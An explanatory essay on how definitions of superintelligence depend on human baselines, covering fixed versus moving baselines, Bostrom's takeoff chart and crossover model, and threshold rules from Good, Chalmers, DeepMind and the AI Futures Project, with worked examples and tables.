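# Superintelligence thresholds and moving human baselines

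## What a threshold and a baseline are

Superintelligence is intelligence that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all fields. This definition compares machines with people, whose performance can change over time. Suppose an AI system can do the work of any researcher alive in 2014 as well as that researcher could then, but better training and methods have since put the best researchers ahead of it. The system meets the threshold "as good as the best researchers" if that means the researchers of 2014, but not if it means those working today. Two people could therefore disagree about whether it has met the threshold while agreeing on everything it can do.

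Their disagreement is about the baseline. A *threshold* is a level of ability that an AI system either has or has not reached. A *baseline* is the human performance used to set the threshold, including whose performance it is, with what tools, at what date and on which tasks. The threshold can be equal to the baseline or above it. "Greatly exceeds" requires a margin, but the definition doesn't specify its size.

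### Why people are the measure

Most definitions in use go back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and counts social skills and wisdom among those fields as well as creativity in science. His 2014 book, in a passage quoted in *AI as IA* (2025), describes an intellect that far exceeds human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". The 2014 book also sets out a series of levels, from a single adult up to something far above all of humanity. Both definitions leave open what the intellect is made of and whether it is conscious. Their breadth excludes Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could do nothing else. It also excludes most of what the US government now calls superintelligence.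 *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that a September 2026 order told federal agencies to use the word for AI in general.

A thermometer measures temperature without using a person as a reference point. No such instrument exists for intelligence, because researchers have not agreed on a capability scale that would place every person and every system on a single line of measured ability. Nothing rules out such a scale in principle. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out that familiar units also depend on consensus. People originally agreed to define the metre as a fraction of the distance from the pole to the equator.

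The most general candidate is the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. It is an agent's average performance over all tasks that a computer could in principle pose, with more weight on the simpler ones. The score doesn't depend on a comparison with people, but nobody can compute it, and nobody knows where a human would fall on it. Legg and Hutter also co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on the path from artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine with the abilities of a typical person) to artificial superintelligence (ASI). The report uses the score to support the idea that intelligence is a continuum, but it locates superintelligence on that continuum by comparison with people, which raises the question "compared to which humans?"

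*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 rubrics for grading how much a question demands in abilities such as logical reasoning and in branches of knowledge. Grades start at zero and have no upper limit. A system's ability is determined by how demanding a question it can handle, so it doesn't depend on other systems' scores. Romero and colleagues adapted these scales so that a question's level depends on the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly. If a tenth as many people can answer questions at each level as at the level below, one person in ten can answer a level 1 question and one in a thousand can answer a level 3 question.

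The steps between levels turned out to be very unequal. Romero and colleagues fitted the scales to test results that they had extended to the world population with the help of language models. Moving up one level reduced the number of people who could succeed by a factor of about 32 for handling a large volume of material and 17 for attention, but hardly at all for comprehension. Superintelligence poses a deeper problem, because levels from 10 up can't be defined by counting the people who reach them. If each level is ten times rarer than the last, a question that only one person on Earth can answer falls a little short of level 10.

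Some researchers would rather drop the comparison with humans. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human baselines have little to do with the route to superhuman ability, and that tests should measure how fast a system adapts to new tasks. But the paper's own definition still relies on a comparison with humans, since it describes a system that can adapt to "exceed humans at any task humans can do".

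### The choices that fix a baseline

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, finds that definitions like "better than humans" don't specify the tasks, the rule for combining results, or what counts as success, so whoever makes the claim can choose them. Reports often leave out such details. *HumanVQA* (2026) reviewed 101 reports on tests for models that answer questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human comparison, and only one of the other 49 gave a time limit.

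The most obvious choice in setting a baseline is whose performance to use. A typical adult, a trained expert, the best human in a field and all of humanity working together perform at very different levels. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then working out what percentage of them a system beats on each of ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. The same data can be used for a low threshold (above the median on all ten) or a much higher one (in the 99th percentile on all ten).

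A single test can have several baselines. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover, and its developers count the moves that people need. They keep three figures: the fewest moves for someone who already understands the puzzle, the best first attempt, and an upper-median first attempt, which they use for scoring. The best first attempt combines the best player's result on each level, so it may not match any one player's performance. Bostrom's "best human brains" are a similar composite, since no one person is best in practically every field.

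Bostrom did not count a company or the scientific community as a superintelligence, because groups do many things much worse than a single brain. For example, he noted that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". Genewein and colleagues nevertheless use large groups of experts as their baseline for superintelligence. They deliberately set the bar that high to avoid drawing an exact line between individuals and collectives.

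A human baseline also depends on which tools people can use. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of questions that people find easy, allowed its human solvers pen and paper or a plain scratchpad and banned calculators, web search and AI. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with experts at choosing and designing experiments. It gave the experts an AI system to write their code, but they had to design the experiments and interpret the results without AI. Both rules are reasonable for what the tests measure, but the baselines describe people with quite different tools.

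Burnell and colleagues want people to have the same tools as the AI system, though they admit that this does not settle everything. If a system can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures its memory. And if its tools count as part of its intelligence, a person could also be said to become more intelligent by picking up a calculator. The human baseline also depends on time and motivation. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, warns that people who lack time, resources or incentives can produce an artificially low baseline, which makes a model look more dangerous than it is.

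The choice of tasks can change a baseline even when no one's ability changes. For *Humanity's First Exam*, four people answered each of 315 draft questions, and 80.3% of their answers were correct. The developers then removed the questions that fewer than three of the four had solved, and trimmed the rest to 136. Of the original answers to those 136 questions, 90.8% were correct.

Last comes the rule for combining results, which can matter as much as the results. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, took ten ability scores that earlier researchers had given to GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025, on a scale where 100% stands for the abilities of a well-educated adult. He combined them with a family of averages,

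$$M_p=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p},$$

where the *s* are the *n* scores and a lower *p* lets a weak score drag the total down further. With *p* = 1, the ordinary average, GPT-5 gets 58%. As *p* approaches 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, and GPT-5 gets 16%. Fourati's own measure, which averages over the whole range from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1, gives 24%. The middle figure is shakier than it looks. GPT-5 had scored zero for storing long-term memories, and a geometric mean with a zero in it is zero; the 16% appears only because Fourati put a tiny positive number in the zero's place.

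The table illustrates these choices with an imagined system that scores 95 out of 100 in mathematics, 85 in medicine and 45 in negotiation, an average of 75. The system's abilities are the same in every row.

| Baseline | Human score | System's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical adults, average of the three fields | 30 | 75 | Passes |
| Today's experts without tools, average | 70 | 75 | Passes |
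| Today's experts with reference works and software, average | 80 | 75 | Fails |
| Experts ten years from now without tools, average | 78 | 75 | Fails |
| Best person in each field, average | 90 | 75 | Fails |
| Best person, mathematics only | 90 | 95 | Passes |
| Today's experts without tools, every field required | 70 in each | 45 in the weakest | Fails |

### Fixed and moving baselines

Whether the researchers who have improved since 2014 and the experts of ten years from now count depends on whether the baseline can change over time. A *fixed baseline* is human ability at a stated date, and later gains don't change it. A *moving baseline* follows human ability as it rises or falls.

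If the baseline is fixed, a system that passes the threshold has passed it permanently. If the baseline moves, an unchanged system can pass today and fail in ten years, or fail today and pass later because people have lost skills. Bostrom's short definitions don't specify a date for the human baseline, so they don't settle the case of the 2014 researchers.

Bostrom expected the human baseline to move. In his short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), he wrote that human brain power is not "an eternally fixed constant" like the speed of light. He listed ways to raise it, including education, infant nutrition, drugs, genetic selection and simple aids like the notepad and the spreadsheet. Societies can also get better at thinking together, for example through scientific journals and peer review.

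Genewein and colleagues treat this as a problem for their own definition, because better technology and education make people more capable and so turn the human threshold into "a moving target". In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and having it do the task. They therefore use a fixed baseline, which requires a system to reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. Such a group could not build a superintelligence first.

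A fixed baseline, such as the abilities of experts in 2010, has its own drawback. Nobody can give those experts a new test as they were then, so any comparison with them has to rely on old records or on a guess about how they would have done.

### Moving goalposts

Moving the goalposts is different from a moving human baseline, though the names are similar. People move the goalposts when they change what they count as intelligence once a machine has it. AI researchers call this habit the AI effect, and chess is the usual example. Many people had taken strong play as a sign of intelligence, but when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, critics answered that it had relied on brute force and had understood nothing. The standard changed because chess no longer counted as a sign of intelligence, not because human players had improved.

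One can tell the two changes apart by testing people again on the same tasks. If their scores have risen, the baseline has moved. If their scores are the same but the threshold is higher, someone has changed how the threshold is defined.

There can be good reasons to raise a threshold by dropping a test. Skill at chess seemed to be evidence of wider ability in people, but a machine that plays superbly and can do nothing else shows that this evidence does not carry over to machines. Dropping chess then removes a bad test. It is not evidence that people have become more able, so a critic who raises a threshold for this reason should not present the change as human progress.

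Machine ability can grow in two ways that human ability cannot easily match. Developers can copy an AI system along with everything it has learned, and run as many copies at once as their computers allow. AI systems can also help build their successors, and a successor that is better at this work can speed up the development of the next one.

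## Bostrom's four levels, from one human to strong superintelligence

The levels in Bostrom's 2014 book come from a chart in chapter 4. Three of the chart's four marks compare an AI system with people, and the fourth concerns who is improving the system.

### The chart

The chart plots the capability of the most advanced AI system against time. The curve rises through the human baseline, the crossover, the civilisation baseline and strong superintelligence, in that order.

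Bostrom defines the human baseline as the ability of "a representative human adult with access to the information sources and technological aids" that are "currently available in developed countries". In 2014, these included a search engine, an online encyclopedia and a spreadsheet. His 1998 definition used the "best human brains" as the comparison instead. The period he calls the *takeoff* begins when a system roughly matches the human baseline.

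A system reaches the civilisation baseline when it equals "the combined intellectual capability of all of humanity". The takeoff ends at strong superintelligence, "a level of intelligence vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". Along the way, the system may pass the crossover, after which its improvement is "mainly driven by the system's own actions" rather than by others' work on it.

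The three comparisons with people have to come in the order drawn, since all of humanity can do more than one adult, and strong superintelligence is far above all of humanity. But Bostrom writes only that a system may pass the crossover at some time during the takeoff, and he later calls it a "variable level". The researcher Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, suggested in *Superintelligence 6*, her October 2014 post on this chapter, that the shape of the curve was probably an example and not a prediction. The same seems true of the crossover's position on it.

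None of Bostrom's four levels marks superintelligence in the ordinary sense. A system that far exceeds the best individuals in virtually all fields must be well above the human baseline, but it need not equal eight billion people working together. For example, Bostrom imagines in the same chapter a system that understands text as well as a ten-year-old, reads at machine speed, and masters everything in the Library of Congress within a few weeks. He calls the resulting system "(at least) weakly superintelligent".

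The four marks also differ in kind. The human baseline and the civilisation baseline are levels of performance, so in principle one could check for them by giving a system and the people the same problems, though in practice nobody can set an exam for all of humanity. Strong superintelligence is a large multiple of the civilisation baseline, but Bostrom doesn't say how large. The crossover is defined by who is responsible for a system's improvement rather than by an amount of ability, so no exam could detect it. Detecting it would take records of how the system was developed. Two identical systems could be on opposite sides of the crossover if a thousand engineers were working on one and nobody on the other.

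In an endnote, Bostrom writes that a system may reach these marks gradually rather than at a definite point, as it overtakes the outside research team on more and more of the tasks involved in improving it. A system might, for example, write most of its successor's code well before it is any good at deciding which experiments to run.

### Crossover and the rate of improvement

The crossover matters because of how Bostrom models the growth of a system's intelligence:

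$$\text{Rate of change in intelligence}=\frac{\text{Optimisation power}}{\text{Recalcitrance}}$$

*Optimisation power* is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort, so a good engineer's hour counts for more than a poor one's. *Recalcitrance* is how hard the system is to improve. The system improves twice as fast if optimisation power doubles and half as fast if recalcitrance doubles, provided the other stays the same.

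Recalcitrance can change as the work goes on. Bostrom compares it to a jigsaw puzzle, where the corners and edges are easy to find, the middle is harder, and the last pieces are easy again because so few places remain. He also imagines a machine that can read the Library of Congress. Its recalcitrance starts very low because its makers can improve it enormously just by giving it more to read. A commenter on Grace's post asked why a machine that reads so fast would not have read most of the internet on its way to human level. Later events support this objection, because developers have trained language models on huge amounts of internet text from the start.

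Bostrom describes the equation as "merely qualitative" until someone specifies how to measure intelligence, effort and recalcitrance. He supports it only by saying that a system improves faster when it receives more effort or responds better to effort. Many formulas have that property, and another participant in the reading group asked why he had chosen a quotient. Grace treated the equation as true by definition, which seems right, because Bostrom also says that anyone who knows the effort and the rate of improvement can calculate the recalcitrance. Suppose a laboratory doubles its effort and progress speeds up by only 50%. The equation still holds, with recalcitrance a third higher. It therefore predicts nothing without an assumption about how recalcitrance will change.

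The equation is more useful for seeing where the effort comes from. Bostrom divides it into the system's own contribution, that of the project building it, and that of the rest of the world:

$$O=O_{\text{system}}+O_{\text{project}}+O_{\text{world}}$$

The last term covers only work that helps this particular system, such as published research and better chips. The system passes the crossover when

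$$O_{\text{system}}>O_{\text{project}}+O_{\text{world}}.$$

Bostrom adds that this should hold across every significant way of improving the system, so a system that wrote all its own code but depended on people for every new idea would not qualify.

At the crossover, the system supplies half of the total effort to improve it. The larger its share, the more a given improvement in the system raises that total. Suppose, for illustration, that a system supplies 10 units of effort, its developers 25 and the rest of the world 5, for a total of 40. If the system becomes 10% better at this work, it supplies 11 units and the total rises to 41, a gain of 2.5%. If the system instead supplies 90 units out of 100, the same 10% improvement raises the total by 9%.

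Passing the crossover doesn't always mean faster progress. In the same example, if most of the engineers leave for another project and the outside effort falls from 30 units to 8, the system's 10 units become the larger part, and it passes the crossover without getting any better. But the total effort has dropped from 40 units to 18, so at the same recalcitrance the system improves less than half as fast as before.

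Grace used Google to show how weak the feedback can be in a real organisation. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster. Its staff use the search engine, so they will work a little faster on the next improvement. But if they spend a couple of minutes a day searching, or about 0.5% of their working time, the change saves them only 0.05%, and the next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast. Further gains in speed won't help much either, since even an instant search engine would save them only the 0.5% (though better answers might save more).

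Grace then imagined a Google that also organised its employees' meals and thoughts and drove their cars. If it improved all these services by 10% at once, its staff might become nearly 10% more productive, and she thought Google would then have reached the crossover. She found this hard to picture, even though Google was perhaps an easier case than most. Her example supports restating the crossover as the point where most of a project's inputs are its own outputs. A company can be very good at its work and still be far from that point if it buys or borrows most of what it uses.

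Bostrom's calculations begin once a system supplies most of the effort of improving itself. The simpler one assumes that recalcitrance is constant and that the system does all of this work. The system then improves at a rate proportional to its intelligence, so its intelligence grows exponentially.

The other calculation is more dramatic. People are applying a constant effort, *c*, and the system's capability doubles every 18 months. For constant effort to have this result, recalcitrance must be falling as the system improves. Bostrom assumes that it goes on falling in the same way after the crossover, when the system adds its own effort, equal to its intelligence *I*:

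$$\frac{dI}{dt}=(c+I)\,I$$

At the crossover *I* equals *c*. Solving the equation from that point, with *t* in months, gives

$$\frac{I}{c}=\frac{1}{2^{\,1-t/18}-1}.$$

The table compares this with what would happen if the outside effort continued alone. The system's intelligence at the crossover counts as 1.

| Months after crossover | Outside effort only | Outside effort and the system's own |
|---|---|---|
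| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| 17 | 1.9 | 25 |

The first doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18. The system becomes a thousand times more capable just before month 18, when the formula goes to infinity. Bostrom offers both calculations as illustrations and doesn't expect capability to actually become infinite, since physical limits on information processing would slow the system down sooner.

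Two features of the model deserve some caution. First, its explosive growth depends largely on falling recalcitrance. With constant recalcitrance, a self-improving system grows exponentially, as many ordinary technologies have done for a while, and never becomes infinitely capable in finite time. Second, the sudden change at the crossover comes from a simplification. Bostrom leaves out the system's contribution before the crossover and then counts it in full, so the total effort doubles at that moment. If the system had contributed in proportion to its intelligence all along, it would already have supplied a third of the effort when it was half as capable, and there would be no sudden change when its share passed one half.

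Grace also doubted whether a project would reach the crossover quickly. She reconstructed Bostrom's argument in ten steps and said she did not think it held. She considered the most controversial step to be the claim that rapid progress at around human level must either become explosive by itself or soon bring the system to the crossover. One objection in the discussion was that projects attract more effort all the time without growing large enough to rival the rest of the world as a source of useful inputs.

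In her post's simple model of this, two projects start at a tenth the size of the world and grow at the same pace at first. One supplies all its own inputs, so it is past the crossover from the start, and its growth becomes explosive much sooner. The other relies mainly on help from the world and reaches the crossover only when it is as large as the world.

Another comment pointed out that even very fast growth need not lead to the crossover. A huge AI project might keep using everyone else's innovations and selling its own. Other AI projects would be part of its outside world, and they might be growing just as fast. Every system could then improve rapidly while still getting most of its improvement from the others. The crossover depends on where one draws the boundary of "the system", and it would come earlier for all AI systems taken together than for any one of them.

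### Flat or rising lines

Bostrom drew the chart to ask how long the takeoff would last, meaning the time from the human baseline to strong superintelligence. He treated when it would begin as a separate question, because a very quick takeoff could still come after a long wait. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. In a slow takeoff, governments would have time to train experts, try out policies and negotiate treaties. In a fast one, people could rely only on preparations they had already made. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff was possible but less likely than a fast or moderate one.

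Bostrom drew the human baseline, the civilisation baseline and strong superintelligence as flat lines, which helps in measuring how long something takes because the start and finish stay fixed. His wording is less clear at first sight, because the aids "currently available" could be those of 2014 or those of the year of reading.

One member of the reading group took the information sources and technical aids in Bostrom's human baseline to be those of the reader's own year, and so argued that the lines should slope upwards. As these resources and means of communication improve (the comment mentions virtual-reality workspaces), a representative adult who uses them can do more, so the human baseline must rise. The member argued that the lines for civilisation and strong superintelligence should rise too, because people would come to take the extra help for granted and expect more of anything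 called superintelligent.

The comment misreads the book. It relies on Bostrom's definition of the human baseline, but a few lines later he says he takes that baseline to be "fixed—anchored to the year 2014, say", even if people have become more capable since. The "say" suggests that he wanted a fixed year but didn't much mind which. He describes the civilisation baseline as "again anchored to the present". He gives no separate anchor for strong superintelligence, but the phrase "contemporary humanity's" ties it to the same period.

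Other parts of the book are consistent with the chart's flat lines. In chapter 3 Bostrom measures superintelligence in groups against the early twenty-first century, and says that today's humanity might already come close to superintelligence by the standards of the Pleistocene. He doesn't mention moving baselines in the endnotes to chapter 4. In one endnote he discusses the long rise in IQ scores and whether it reflected a real gain in intelligence, but he raises it in connection with the shrinking benefits of better nutrition and doesn't apply it to the chart.

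The crossover depends on the work people are doing on the system when it reaches that level, with whatever skills and tools they then have, whereas the other three levels are tied to a date. If engineers become more productive, the system has to contribute more to outweigh them, so this threshold can rise while the other three stay fixed. In principle, a system could reach strong superintelligence before the crossover.

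The case for rising lines is better as a proposal than as a reading of Bostrom. Judging whether people can still check a system's work, or compete with it, requires knowing what people can do at that time, which a flat line fixed at 2014 abilities doesn't show. But a flat line does suit Bostrom's question about how long a machine takes to improve by a given amount, because changes in human ability don't affect the measurement.

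The slope matters more in a slower takeoff. Bostrom estimates that improvements in networks and organisations raise humanity's total capacity by perhaps a couple of percent a year. Suppose the lines rise by 2% a year and the finish is initially a thousand times higher than the start (an invented figure). A system that doubles in capability every year reaches the fixed finish in about 10 years and the rising one three or four months later. A system that doubles every ten years takes about 100 years to reach the fixed finish and 140 to reach the rising one. In a takeoff lasting days, the lines would rise too little to notice.

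Flat lines are therefore a harmless simplification for the kinds of takeoff Bostrom thought likely, but a serious one for a slow takeoff. The 2% may also be too low in a slow takeoff, because people would have decades to use ever better AI tools. As the comment also pointed out, a team with such tools might count as strongly superintelligent by the standards of 2014.

### How far above humanity is "vastly"?

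Bostrom's definition of strong superintelligence fixes the date of the human baseline, but he gives no number for "vastly". He comes closest in chapter 3, where he considers a mind that is like a human one "but much faster". He takes "much" there to mean something like "multiple orders of magnitude", which is at least a hundredfold, and trusts readers to interpret it sensibly. If "vastly" means the same, a system twice as capable as all of humanity would be above the civilisation baseline but still well short of strong superintelligence.

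"Twice as capable" is hard to interpret. Doing the same work in half the time is a clear enough idea, but being twice as good at philosophy is not. The chart also has only one vertical axis, although abilities do not all rise together. Bostrom acknowledges in an endnote about another drawing in the chapter that he showed ability as a single dimension for simplicity and could have used a profile with many dimensions. Suppose a system does mathematics a thousand times faster than all the world's mathematicians together but is only as good as humanity at running an economy. Bostrom's wording doesn't settle whether its intelligence is vastly greater than humanity's or merely equal to it in the respect that matters most.

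The vagueness of "vastly" affects the length of the takeoff, which the chart was meant to show. One person might put strong superintelligence at a thousand times a system's level at the crossover, and another at a million times. If the system's capability doubles every 18 months, they will disagree by about 15 years over when the takeoff ended. In Bostrom's model of a self-improving system with falling recalcitrance, the two dates are less than a day apart. He expected growth of roughly that kind, so leaving "vastly" undefined made little difference, but anyone who expects steady doubling needs a number.

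## Definitions that compare AI with individual people

Most definitions of superintelligence compare a system with individual people rather than with humanity as a whole. The person may be a typical professional, an expert or the best in each field. Definitions also differ in how far above that person the system must be. Some require it to exceed everyone, some require it to reach a percentile of a stated population, and some set the margin as a multiple of the gap between top and typical people. When people improve, the thresholds move by different amounts, and sometimes in opposite directions.

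### Exceeding everyone

The statistician I. J. Good gave the earliest well-known definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". To meet this definition, a machine must outperform the cleverest person in every intellectual activity by a wide margin.

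Good set so high a threshold because he thought a machine that met it could design better machines than people can, since designing machines is an intellectual activity. That conclusion doesn't require a machine to surpass people at "all" intellectual activities, because one that excelled at designing machines but was bad at poetry would do just as well. The definition may also be too weak. Teams design computers, and a machine could surpass every engineer individually while achieving less than all of them together. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) notes that many people have questioned Good's claim that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. One position he describes, which he attributes roughly to the economist Robin Hanson, is that any single AI would matter little compared with an economy of more than seven billion people.

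Good doesn't say whether "any man" includes people not yet born. If it does, nobody could ever confirm that a machine had met the definition, because someone cleverer might be born later. His argument suggests a more practical comparison with the designers working when the machine is built, because it has to beat them to design a better machine than they did.

Bostrom's 1998 definition relaxes Good's "all" to "practically every field". In 2009 he wrote of an intelligence that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain". In his 2014 book, a superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every domain that matters. This version omits "best", so a literal reader could think it compares superintelligence with typical people. Bostrom probably didn't mean to lower the threshold, since chapter 3 of the same book compares superintelligence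 with the best current human minds.

Unlike these versions, *The Singularity* (2010), by the philosopher David Chalmers, distinguishes being above the best people from being far above them. It defines "AI+" as AI that is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", which Chalmers also calls superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He needed both levels because he was breaking Good's argument into steps, and the step from AI+ to AI++ is the most disputed. In a later reply to critics, he dropped the comparison with a mouse and described superintelligence as "intelligence of far greater than human levels".

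Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) defines superhuman performance, its highest level, as outperforming 100% of humans, with no minimum margin. A system that does this over a wide range of tasks is a superintelligence. A system slightly better than the best person at everything would therefore be a superintelligence under DeepMind's definition and an AI+ under Chalmers's, but it would not meet Good's or Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

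The rule is also very easy to satisfy on tasks that people can't do at all. Morris and colleagues mention decoding thoughts from brain signals and communicating with animals as skills a superintelligence might have. A system that could do either, even badly, would outperform every human.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of AI progress, includes a milestone that requires even less in each field. A "top-human-expert-dominating AI", or TED-AI, only has to be "at least as good as top human experts" in nearly every kind of cognitive work. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) keeps this wording. But these experts are many different people, so a TED-AI would still be more capable overall than anyone alive. Similarly, Genewein and colleagues think a system that performs at expert level across a broad set of tasks, but never above it, would arguably be a form of superintelligence,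 though one below their own threshold.

If a definition requires AI to outperform every person, only the most capable people affect the threshold. A single prodigy can raise it, but better schooling for the other 99% does not. Population growth can also raise it, because the best of a larger group is usually better. If an ability follows a normal curve, the best of 100 people will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, the best of 10,000 just under 4, and the best of eight billion about 6.4.

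This makes the rule hard to test. A laboratory whose system beats all 100 people in a sample is still far from showing that the system outperforms 100% of humans. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the highest score in their sample on every faculty. They called this a somewhat stronger test than the 99th percentile, but noted that it is difficult to estimate the uncertainty of a maximum.

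### A percentile of a stated population

Morris and colleagues use percentiles to define three levels below superhuman. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system the 90th, and an "Exceptional" system (called "Virtuoso" until a 2025 revision) the 99th. The lowest AI level, "Emerging", covers systems equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. A general system's overall level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, for example, Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging overall.

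The word "skilled" limits the population for each task to adults who have the relevant skill, so the scheme compares a system's English writing only with that of literate, fluent speakers. Burnell and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, instead sample educated adults in general. The same percentile can represent very different levels of ability in these two populations. Suppose one adult in a thousand is a professional mathematician and every professional is better at mathematics than everyone else. A system at the 99th percentile of adults would then be worse than every professional, while a system at the 99th percentile of professionals would be better than nearly all of them.

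*A Definition of AGI* (2025), the source of the GPT-5 scores that Fourati recombined, compares AI with one imagined person, a "well-educated adult", rather than using percentiles. Its scale ends at 100%, so it can show how far a system falls short of that adult but not how far it surpasses them.

Improvements elsewhere in the population don't move a percentile threshold. If the best 1% of surgeons get better, the 90th percentile stays the same. But the threshold can move when nobody's ability changes, because people join and leave the population. A system that translates better than 45 of a country's 100 translators would be just below Competent. If 30 beginners who were all worse than the system then entered the profession, it would beat 75 of 130 translators, or 58%, and count as Competent. If AI instead drove out the 30 weakest of the original translators by taking over their work, it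 would raise its own threshold, and the system would beat only 15 of the remaining 70, or 21%.

Fixing the population at a stated date removes this problem, but the tasks can still change. Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks, and they hesitate to say what share of the tasks a system must pass. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* criticises the scheme for not fully specifying how percentiles correspond to levels and for having no set procedure for changing the levels or the tests. Two careful evaluators could use the same percentiles and still give a system different levels.

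A percentile also can't express a large margin. Once a system beats everyone, its percentile stops rising, however much better it becomes.

### A multiple of a human gap

The AI Futures Project avoids this problem by using the differences between people as a unit. Under its definition, a superintelligence must lead the best humans in nearly every kind of cognitive task, by a gap "2x greater" than the best humans' lead over the median professional. A formula in the notes shows that "2x greater" means twice as large, not three times. The forecast applies the same rule to a narrower milestone, the "superintelligent AI researcher", which it compares with the top and median researchers at a leading AI company.

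The group's "automated coder" milestone works differently. It was originally defined as an AI that could do as much coding alone as a company's human coders could without AI. In a mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project described it as an AI that the leading company would keep over its human software engineers if it had to give up one or the other for coding. This version compares how useful the two are and needs no scale of ability. The threshold also changes with the staff, since better engineers would be harder to give up.

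A gap rule is easy to write down. If *B* is the ability of the best human, *M* that of the median professional and *k* the multiple, the threshold *T* is

$$T=B+k(B-M)=(1+k)B-kM.$$

With *B* = 100, *M* = 60 and *k* = 2, the human gap is 40 and the threshold is 180. Chalmers's AI++ is also a gap rule, with *k* = 1 and a mouse in place of the median professional. If the mouse scores 0, his threshold is 200. The table shows how the thresholds under these and two simpler rules change when people improve and the mouse doesn't.

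| Change in people | Equal the best | Equal the median | AI Futures gap rule | Chalmers's mouse rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60 | 180 | 200 |
| Everyone gains 10 | 110 | 70 | 190 | 220 |
| Only the best gain 10 | 110 | 60 | 210 | 220 |
| Only the median gains 10 | 100 | 70 | 160 | 200 |

If everyone gains 10 points, the human gap stays at 40 and the AI Futures threshold rises by 10. If only the best humans gain 10 points, the starting point rises and the gap widens, so the threshold rises by 30. The rule is also sensitive to errors in the best human's score, which is the hardest human score to measure. An error of 5 points in that score shifts the threshold by 15.

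The bottom row is strange because the threshold falls from 180 to 160 when the median professional improves and nobody gets worse. A system at 170 therefore becomes a superintelligence without changing, even though the people it is compared with are more capable. If the median rose to match the best, the threshold would be 100, and a system that only equalled the best human would qualify. It is just as odd that the threshold would rise to 200 if typical professionals lost skills and the median fell to 50.

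Whether the threshold should fall when typical professionals improve depends on the purpose of the definition. The gap is supposed to show what a large difference in ability looks like, and in a population where the best are only a little better than the rest, a smaller lead might seem just as remarkable. A falling threshold is therefore reasonable if the question is how a system would strike the people around it. It is a flaw if the question is whether people can check the system's work or compete with it, because improvement among typical professionals can only help them do so.

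One could repair it fairly easily by measuring the gap once, at a stated date, and using that measurement as a constant unit. If the unit is fixed at 40, the threshold is always 80 above the best human. It rises from 180 to 190 if the best improve by 10, whether or not everyone else improves, and stays at 180 if only the median improves.

The AI Futures Project's version largely avoids the problem. Its notes describe a superintelligence as a system that, "if dropped into present day" with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States at the required level. If "present day" means the end of 2025, when the forecast came out, the baseline is fixed and later changes in *B* or *M* don't matter. The notes also replace the actual median professional with what the median would be if everyone who took the SATs (US college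 entrance tests) had trained for the job, so admitting many weak recruits to a profession doesn't change its threshold.

### When does a gap mean something?

This arithmetic assumes that one can subtract one person's ability from another's. Rankings don't allow this, because they show that Ann is better than Bob and Bob better than Carl, but not whether Ann is further ahead of Bob than Bob is of Carl. Even with exact measurements, the threshold can depend on whether the gap between people is measured by subtraction or by ratio. Suppose the median worker solves 10 problems a day and the best solves 40. By subtraction, the gap is 30, so a system twice that far above the best must solve 100 a day. By ratio, the best worker is four times as fast as the median, and applying that factor twice more gives a threshold of 640 a day.

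Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion also requires a scale that measures the size of increases in intelligence. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, Chalmers says the key issue is whether an increase in a system's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design, which one can't tell without such a scale.

The AI Futures Project takes its unit from rarity. To place a system, one imagines an endless supply of people produced by the same process as the real population, for example by sampling from parallel Earths. One then finds the share of these people that the system would beat, and converts that share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Writing *s* for the result, the superintelligent researcher has to satisfy

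$$s_{\text{AI}}-s_{\text{top}}=2\,(s_{\text{top}}-s_{\text{median}}).$$

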